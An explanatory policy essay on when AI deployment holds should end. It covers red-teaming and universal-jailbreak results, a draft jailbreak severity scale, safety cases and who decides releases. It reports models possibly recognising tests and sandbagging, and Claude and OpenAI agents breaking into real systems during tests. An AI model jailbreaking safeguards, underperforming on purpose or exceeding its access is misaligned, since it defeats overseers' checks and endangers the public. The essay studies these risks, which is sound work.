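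The first lawsuit came on 23 June from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law and every other statute that might apply. It also invoked the principle that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court had used that principle in February to strike down some of President Trump's tariffs.

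Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion dropped the case once it had access again. No court had ruled on the order. The government is in a strong position, though its legal case may be weak, because a company that receives such a letter on a Friday evening faces criminal penalties if it guesses wrong, and the government can withdraw the order before a judge examines it.

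### Withdrawing a model and delaying one

Fable 5 had been public for a little over three days when the government switched it off. Legion said the model was already integral to building and running its product, and that losing it threatened the company's survival. Such heavy dependence on so new a model would be surprising, and Legion had a reason to exaggerate because it made the claim in a lawsuit. Other users were affected too. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model.

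Some customers may not have known they depended on a suspended model, because business software can be set to adopt the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their sales tools, coding systems and automated agents for hidden connections. Companies that could switch back to Opus 4.8 still had to check that their products worked.

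Two weeks later, the government asked for a restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The public waited 13 days for Sol and went without Fable 5 for about 18. Sol's delay kept a better tool from people who could have used it, but it didn't break anyone's product, since almost nobody had built anything on Sol. Rasser (2026) adds in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that companies can plan for a review with a fixed length, whereas nobody knew in June how long the shutdown would last.

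A withdrawal also comes too late to prevent some of the harm. Anyone who used the jailbreak during those three days kept whatever Fable 5 had written. The government could prevent further use because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would have done almost nothing to stop people from using the model.

A longer delay might not have avoided the problem, though. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, yet Amazon's warning still reached officials two days after release. Testers will always miss something, so a government worried about these models needs a way to act after release as well as before.

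That action can be narrower than a complete shutdown. Anthropic was already sending blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. It could have sent every security-related request there for two weeks while it trained the new classifier, and a student asking about statistics would have noticed nothing. Rasser suggests that a narrow jailbreak should normally lead to a repair and closer monitoring. If Sacks's account is accurate, the government offered Anthropic the chance to make a repair, and the company shares the blame for what followed. Anthropic's public statements don't mention an offer that allowed enough time for a repair.

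The withdrawal had a drawback that a delay would probably have avoided, because it showed foreign customers that Washington could, without notice, switch off a product they were already using. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls had already pushed foreign buyers towards other suppliers of satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment. He expected the same risk with AI. He also doubted that any technical repair to a model's safeguards would be permanent.

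## What evidence is enough to lift a hold?

Developers and governments have not agreed on how much evidence a developer needs to lift a deployment hold. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it hoped to offer the public a model of that level once new safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it released Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It published many test results but does not appear to have said beforehand which results would be enough.

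To justify lifting a hold, a developer can argue that the model is less capable than feared, that the safeguards work, that other available models already pose the same risk, or that the outside world has had time to prepare. Working safeguards are usually the best reason, because the developer can test them within weeks and improve them if they fail. But the tests only measure how much effort an attack takes and can't prove that one is impossible.

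### The model is less capable than feared

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary hacking model, held it back after it wrote working attacks in an early test. Closer study then suggests that the attacks work only on software without its normal defences. If that is right, the developer can release Heron without better classifiers.

To support this argument, the developer has to give Heron every advantage a determined attacker would have, including good tools, many attempts and a version trained not to refuse. Heron then has to fail anyway, preferably at tasks easier than the attack the developer fears. If it fails without those advantages, the reason may be that the test was poor.

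A test also stops being useful once a model passes nearly all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rates the risk from automated AI research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, says the company was less confident in this judgement than before because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that METR tried in June to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work alone on software tasks but could not get a result. A developer shouldn't treat an inconclusive test as evidence of safety.

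Experts can also disagree about what the evidence means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic had promised to hold a model back until experts agreed it was below that threshold, METR's doubts would have kept the hold in place.

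METR saw a private version of the report and a lot of other confidential data, most of which the public could not see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. A developer that lifts a hold on such evidence may therefore be asking the public to trust a close judgement about secret data.

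The argument that a model can't do something dangerous also gets weaker with time, because users will find better prompts and connect the model to better tools. A developer that releases a model on that basis should keep checking that it still can't.

### What red-teaming can show

Most of the evidence that safeguards work comes from people trying to break them. The results can change a lot from one round to the next, as an experiment from early 2025 shows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

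In February 2025 Anthropic put a revised version online and invited the public to attack it. Within about a week, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two groups spent a similar number of hours and got opposite results, although they were testing different systems, since the revised version refused far fewer harmless requests.

Outsiders have also tested other kinds of safeguard. METR's *Updates* page reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The table compares their result with the classifier tests.

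| Target | Attackers and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype weapons classifiers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| The revised classifiers, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak; four people passed all levels |
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers, 2026 | Outside bounty hunters, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers, 2026 | Britain's AISI, a brief first test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
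| OpenAI's internal monitoring, 2026 | Two outside researchers, three weeks | Several new weaknesses |

Red-teaming is good at exposing weak safeguards. In 2025, US government testers at CAISI tried a common jailbreak on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

When the case for lifting a hold rests on stronger safeguards, the useful test result is how long it took to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. One model took about 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours. That is a big improvement, but an extortion gang could easily spend 7 hours on an attack.

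A test report should therefore say how much testing was done as well as what it found. When Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards, it didn't give the hours of testing, the number of testers or the success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI tested for two days or two months.

### Why finding nothing proves so little

Suppose Heron has a universal jailbreak that would take skilled testers 1,000 hours to find on average, and that each hour has the same chance of success. The chance that 1,000 hours of testing will miss it is e^(−1), or about 37%.

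If 1,000 hours of testing turn up no universal jailbreak, the rule of three used for clean sessions in a staged rollout gives 95% confidence only that finding one would take more than about 330 hours on average. Even a jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours on average to find should be found about 100 times if the public attacks Heron for 100,000 hours with equal skill.

Hours of testing also vary in value, because some attackers are much better than others. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) tested this with language models as the attackers. It ran four kinds of jailbreak on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 target models, and modelled success as depending on the capability gap between attacker and target. A weak attacker's failure is poor evidence that a strong one would fail, and criminals will have stronger models to help them next year.

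A bounty may also miss some jailbreaks, because a tester who could sell one to criminals for more than the reward has a reason not to report it. Employees and trusted outside testers have less reason to hide what they find, so a developer should use them as well.

Red-teamers also normally attack a product with its safeguards on, so they won't discover that the safeguards were left off elsewhere by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger. But Anthropic didn't notice the gap for eleven months, and testing the public product would not have revealed it.

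The value of a record without incidents also depends on how well the developer searched for them. In July 2026, after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The larger scan is good evidence, but a developer that had lifted a hold after the first search would have relied on a count that was too low.

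### How serious is a jailbreak?

Testers nearly always find a jailbreak, so the people deciding whether to lift a hold need a way to tell serious ones from trivial ones. In June 2026, after the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic proposed a common scale for doing this with cyber jailbreaks. Its more detailed draft, which followed, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

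The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist. The top score is for help that matches or greatly speeds up experts and could have severe consequences.
- Breadth measures how many different targets and kinds of attack the method works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
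- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

The assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The assessor may raise the level afterwards, for example if the jailbreak revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

Suppose Heron's developer learns of two jailbreaks. One, a prompt posted on a public forum, gets Heron to write expert-level attacks on almost any target on the first attempt. The other comes from a trusted tester who spent three months getting Heron to find and exploit one unknown flaw in a hospital drug pump. It works about once in 40 attempts, and the tester has told only the developer.

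| | Prompt on a forum | Drug pump method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Full score | Full score, since no other tool finds the flaw |
| Breadth | Full score | Zero, since it works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Full score | Low, since it takes skill and many attempts |
| Discoverability | Full score | Zero, since it took months and remains confidential |
| Level | CJS-4 | Well below the forum prompt at first, but the assessor could raise it |

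The forum prompt resembles one of Anthropic's own examples. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company gave a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. It gave a CJS-0 rating to a well-known attack on website databases, copied from common tutorials.

The drug pump case shows why the assessor needs the power to raise a level. A narrow, secret method may not threaten many people, but it could kill a patient if it leaked. The score also has to change if the method leaks.

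Adding the scores also lets a jailbreak get a high total for being public, easy and broad, even if it gives attackers only a little help. Only a score of exactly zero for capability gain rules this out. Multiplying capability gain by the other scores would reflect risk better, though small disagreements about one score would then matter more.

The scale is still not an agreed standard. At the end of November, Anthropic still called it an early draft on its page, and there was no sign that another developer or a government had adopted it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea with the common scoring system for software flaws and argues that people need a shared way to describe a problem they can never fully solve.

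A shared scale would be most useful if someone other than the developer did the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave wrote that developers listen to his organisation's reports but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee they will act. His group tests models for many developers before release, so an unknown researcher probably has less influence. The draft also doesn't specify which level should prevent a release or reinstate a hold.

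### Other models already pose the same risk

Suppose somebody publishes an open-weight model six months later that can write all the attacks in the forum prompt example. The prompt then adds no capability, so its rating drops from CJS-4 to CJS-0 even though Heron's answers haven't changed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been very dangerous, but today every scanner can find it.

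A developer can use the same reasoning, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, to lift a pointless hold. For example, keeping Heron from the hospital engineer is pointless when the extortionist can already download an equally capable model.

A comparison with a rival's model has to cover the same dangerous tasks and the versions an attacker could use. A rival's release behind strong classifiers doesn't justify releasing Heron behind weak ones. The rival model also has to be available already. If two developers are each holding back a dangerous model and each expects the other to release soon, both may end their holds even though neither model was public.

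Even honest comparisons with the current risk can let the total risk rise. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and a developer may release any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the current risk. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. After ten releases that each add the full 0.2 points, the chance is 3%, even though every developer has followed the rule and can say that its own model made little difference.

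The result depends on which baseline a developer uses. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls the choice of baseline an open question. Anthropic uses two baselines. Its jailbreak scale compares a model with the tools available at the time, but for its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

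Measuring against a fixed baseline reveals the slow increase. In the example, the second release would bring the total risk to 0.4 points above the original 1%, so a limit of 0.2 points above that baseline would block it. But a fixed baseline can also block a model that adds no risk because equivalent models are already widely available. Developers should report both the risk their model adds and the total it adds to.

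Anthropic's policy partly does this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from what others have done. If it thinks the risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own model adds little to that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

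Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to approve a Risk Report. If the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the report. This makes it harder to quietly justify a release by arguing that it adds little risk. Total risk could still rise, because ten developers' boards could each approve one small increase. Only a limit that applies to all developers would prevent that.

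### The outside world has had time to prepare

A hold on a hacking model gives defenders time to repair software, so a developer could lift the hold once defenders have finished the most urgent repairs. Counting the flaws found isn't enough, because somebody has to write a repair for each one, the software's maintainers have to accept it, and users such as hospitals have to install it before it protects them. In OpenAI's scheme with Trail of Bits, maintainers had accepted about 69% of the repairs by the autumn.

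Publishing a fix can also endanger anyone slow to install it. Anthropic notes in its description of Fable 5's safeguards that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a public report or from the fix itself. The best evidence is therefore the share of affected machines running the fixed version. A company can measure this for a browser that updates itself, but will struggle to do so for an old hospital scanner.

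An open-ended condition, such as the US official's demand in June that the government first strengthen its own systems, can justify a hold forever, because every stronger model will find more flaws in them. A developer or government that imposes such a condition should name the systems it is waiting for and set a date.

In biology, preparation might mean better detection of outbreaks and larger stocks of protective equipment. Those projects can take years, but open-weight developers have recently needed only months to catch up with the best closed models. A developer can therefore rarely expect preparations to be finished before others catch up and the hold loses its value.

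### Putting the arguments into a safety case

A safety case combines such arguments in one document. It starts with an overall claim, such as "the public can use Heron without causing significantly more successful cyberattacks". The developer divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. This lets a critic see which claims the conclusion depends on and challenge the weakest. Engineers have long used safety cases for dangerous installations such as nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

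Small doubts about each part of a safety case add up quickly. Suppose Heron's safety case needs four claims to be true: the developer has measured the model's full ability, the red-teamers were as skilled as real attackers, the classifiers run wherever they should, and nobody can steal the weights. If the developer is 90% sure of each claim and errors are independent, it can be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9^4). Extra layers of protection help, because monitoring may catch an attack that the classifiers miss.

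Anthropic's August Risk Report contains a safety case about misalignment, with eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and a third is that the company would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if such misalignment did exist. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

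A safety case based on a model's goals is much weaker if the model can recognise tests, because the evidence about those goals comes from watching what it does. A thousand clean tests may then show only that the model behaves well in tests. A working exploit that a red-teamer gets out of Heron, by contrast, is dangerous whether or not the model knew it was being tested. A model that recognises tests might also deliberately fail them to hide an ability, which would undermine the evidence that it is too weak to cause serious harm.

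Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that plans to have outsiders verify safety cases go beyond what the science can currently support. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores may mean only that training taught the model to game the tests. This is a good reason to distrust a simple pass or fail, but outside reviewers can still find weak arguments, as METR has.

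### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety cases

Anthropic began publishing such arguments in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that misaligned actions by the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the evidence about its behaviour.

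By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the new rating as their best guess. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

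They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer can believe both that a danger is unlikely and that the tests would probably miss it. The second judgement matters more in deciding whether to lift a hold, because the tests are meant to give a warning when the first judgement is wrong.

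The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Because the review strongly criticises Anthropic, the company's veto gives less reason to doubt it than it would if the review were favourable.

METR's main reason for accepting the low rating may not hold for long. In November it thought it plausible that the same July models had crossed the early warning threshold for automating research. The threshold concerns research ability rather than skill at deceiving people, so crossing it wouldn't prove METR's October judgement wrong. But developers are trying hard to make their models more capable, so limited ability will eventually stop being a reason to think them safe.

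Under its policy, Anthropic expects a safety case to rely heavily on a model's limited abilities at first, and later to need better evidence about monitoring and the model's behaviour. Anthropic wants analysts to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence once those systems do much of the research behind a safety case. The August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't show that Claude is trustworthy.

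### What a standard written in advance would contain

The developer of Heron could publish the conditions for release on the day it announces the hold:

- It names the danger precisely, for example "unaided attacks on well-defended software", and states which arguments can end the hold.
- It describes the ability tests and treats a result as inconclusive if Heron passes everything or the testers can't measure its limit. An inconclusive result doesn't count in favour of release.
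- It requires 3,000 hours of red-teaming by outsiders who know how the classifiers work. Release has to wait while any known jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher still works.
- It has an outsider check that the safeguards run on every route to the model, including those that contractors use.
- If it relies on comparisons with other models, it names those models and a fixed baseline, and reports both the added and the total risk.
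- If it is waiting for repairs, it names the systems and the share of machines that must have the repair.
- It sets a date for repeating the tests after release and says which discoveries would bring back the hold.
- It publishes the results, with a statement from an outside reviewer on whether any secret evidence affected the conclusion.

Anthropic's experience suggests that developers shouldn't fix too much in advance. In October 2024 it stopped using predefined tests and began requiring a broader argument that a model was far enough below a threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Heron's developer could therefore fix the question and the required result, but allow a harder test to replace an easier one. It should announce the replacement before running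 it, so that nobody can choose a test after seeing which one Heron passes.

The figures would still be a matter of judgement. If red-teamers spend 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak, the developer can be 95% confident only that equally skilled attackers would need more than about 1,000 hours to find one. Five attackers working full time could reach that total in five weeks.

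## Who should decide that a hold ends?

At present the developer decides when a hold ends, unless a government finds a legal way to prevent the release. Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the ordinary decision to top executives, and neither gives outside testers a veto. It would be better to divide the job. A legislature should set the acceptable level of risk, evaluators the developer doesn't choose should test the model, and a public authority should be able to prolong a hold only if it gives written reasons by a deadline. US drug regulators already follow similar rules, although AI differs from drugs in ways that limit the comparison.

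### Decision rights inside the companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision together. Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The two decision-makers then judge whether it is adequate and what it means for releases, and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The policy has no stated procedure for disagreements between them. It also gives the board no explicit power to reverse an ordinary release, though a board can normally replace a chief executive.

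The board and the Trust need to approve a Risk Report only if it relies heavily on marginal risk. Because these reports don't appear with every model, a hold that begins and ends between two reports might never need approval from either body.

Anthropic must also arrange an outside review when the Trust requests one, or when the public version of a report on a highly capable model leaves out important evidence. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who see a nearly complete report and may publish their criticisms, including criticisms of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, but the board can see the report before the comments arrive. Reviewers can embarrass the company but can't stop a release, and METR's harsh review in October didn't oblige Anthropic to withdraw anything.

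Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Roughly once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group of staff. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who objects would be opposing the person who gave them their seat.

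Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI explicitly allows its board to reverse a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter became the committee's chair in 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left it. The framework doesn't name the members of the advisory group.

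For legal purposes in California and the EU, OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers readers back to the same decision process. The framework makes the board of OpenAI Ireland responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU, but doesn't specify whether that board could block a European release that the chief executive had approved.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework names three committees that could approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework doesn't specify which committee prevails if they disagree.

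| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Publish a review; no veto |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Test the model or safeguards when OpenAI thinks it warranted; no veto |
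| Google DeepMind | Company experts | Company governance bodies | Not specified | No veto |

### Letting the company decide and publish its reasons

Supporters of this arrangement can point out that the developer knows its model best and can act fastest. One day after OpenAI came to think that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, it announced this, and no outside body could have assessed the evidence so quickly. Companies also held back several models in 2026 though no law required it. Altman adds an argument about freedom, telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's agency (quoted in Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*).

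A developer may end a hold too early because it earns the revenue from a release and pays for only part of the harm. Suppose that releasing Heron, the imaginary hacking model, a month early earns its developer $50 million and gives everyone else benefits worth $100 million. There is also a 3% chance that extortionists use it to do $10 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $300 million. Society's expected net loss is $150 million. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $30 million, and it expects to gain $20 million by releasing early.

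Even an honest company can interpret its own rules in its own favour. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved looked "awfully like" one that met OpenAI's criteria for the Critical level. OpenAI had not designated that model Critical, since on 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating at that level. Calvin was judging from outside and may have been wrong, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question.

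A company can also change the people who decide and the rules they follow. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was still preparing the new version, after warning that Astra might be at that level. The new rules might well have been better, but OpenAI was writing them when it already had a model that would have to meet them.

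Publishing reasons helps only if readers can check them and do something about a bad decision. Outsiders can do more about a wrong release than about a wrong hold, because the victims of a release may sue. A hospital that goes without Heron for six months because Heron's developer was too cautious has no one to appeal to.

### Having independent auditors certify the safeguards

Anthropic's policy suggests that, in the near future, auditors or standards bodies could review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary agreements. Supporters hope these reviewers would have technical skill and be independent of both the developer's sales department and the government. An auditor who reviews several developers can also apply one standard to all of them.

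Anthropic has since included a role for evaluators in a draft bill that it showed to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

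The rule on payment prevents the crudest form of bribery but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If Heron's developer can choose its evaluator, a firm that fails Heron this year may lose next year's contract, even though this year's fee was fixed. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point and warns against reviewers whose revenue and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. A better rule would have every developer pay into a common fund and let the department assign the evaluators.

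Expertise is also scarce. METR's reviewers needed confidential data to assess Anthropic and still found much of the evidence ambiguous. A certificate could make such a judgement look more certain than it is. An evaluator that wrongly certifies Heron risks its reputation and perhaps its registration, but if it wrongly refuses, it mostly risks losing the developer as a client. Evaluators therefore have an incentive to approve, since the developer pays their fee and is the one who would complain about a refusal.

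### Requiring a public authority's approval

A government can consider harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and voters can eventually remove it. It also has classified information about attackers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, CAISI already tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release, under voluntary agreements with major developers. In its policy, Anthropic favours mandatory oversight in the long run, with third parties deciding which developers must defend their safety and whether their arguments are adequate. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their standards so that developers can't benefit from choosing the country with the weakest ones.

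Anthropic had asked for governments to have the legal power to block risky models, in a framework covered on 10 June by *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). Its complaint about the Commerce Department's order two days later was therefore mainly about the lack of process and evidence.

OpenAI objected to the process too. When it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, it wrote that this kind of government control over access should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, asks for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments.

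OpenAI went further on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each agreed threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going on. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal leaves open the exact first threshold and how to pass it. Those details would determine how much power anyone had to stop a developer.

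The two companies agree more than their June statements suggest. Both accept outside tests, and both object to officials deciding privately who may use a model. Anthropic has been more specific about when the government should be able to block a model.

Political pressure is the greatest danger of government approval. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." During the Fable 5 shutdown, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the hold might end with an "attitude fix", which has nothing to do with a model's safety. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the government might use its period of early access under the June executive order to win concessions from developers. The government could also widen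 or narrow its review without telling the public, because the thresholds are classified.

Officials also have a reason to wait too long. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of an extortion wave from Heron to 0.5%. The expected damage would fall to $50 million, and releasing Heron a month early would now leave society $100 million better off. But newspapers would blame the official who approved Heron if an attack happened, while few people would notice the hospitals that went without it if the official refused. An authority should therefore have to explain its refusals as well as its approvals.

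| Test | Company decides | Auditors certify | Public authority approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | It profits from releasing | Serious if the developer chooses and pays them | No sales to protect, but officials may favour or punish companies |
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Strong but scarce, and dependent on access | Knows about classified threats but needs the developer's data |
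| Speed | Can take days | Probably weeks | Anything from days to many months |
| Political pressure | Mostly indirect, through contracts and threats | Less direct | Direct |
| Cost of wrongly blocking | Lost sales | A lost client | Falls mainly on developers and users |
| Cost of wrongly releasing | Lawsuits and lost trust; victims bear most of the harm | Lost reputation | Public blame |

### A court as a check on the government

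Anthropic's draft AI bill would let a judge in Washington decide whether to halt a frontier model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The company confirmed in October that it was circulating the text. The Commerce Department would have to request the order and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

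These numbers are close to ones already in use. Politico noted the similarity to California's law, and OpenAI's governance framework also refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. Suppose evaluators find that Heron's classifiers miss a third of attacks. Extortionists could easily do $1 billion of damage over a year, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent until someone had planned an attack. For a model that thousands of criminals could use within hours of release, the legal test should be how likely serious harm is if the release goes ahead, not whether a particular attack is about to happen.

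A point in the draft's favour is that its test would probably have prevented the June shutdown. The jailbreak that prompted the shutdown exposed flaws that weaker public models could also find, so the department would have struggled to show that Fable 5 added an imminent risk of catastrophe.

*Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that some critics called the proposal autocratic and argued that it lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, replies that a threshold for government intervention doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. He thinks an enforceable test is far more useful than voluntary principles, but warns that a regulated company tends to propose standards it can meet, and that much depends on the definitions, the burden of proof and who may bring a case. Nobody had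 published the full text, so outsiders couldn't tell what a developer would have to prove to get a block lifted.

The draft would also override some state laws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, this would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. That would spare developers from conflicting orders, but it would leave no alternative if the department ignored a danger for political reasons. Letting state attorneys general take the same evidence to the same court would reduce this risk without creating fifty different standards.

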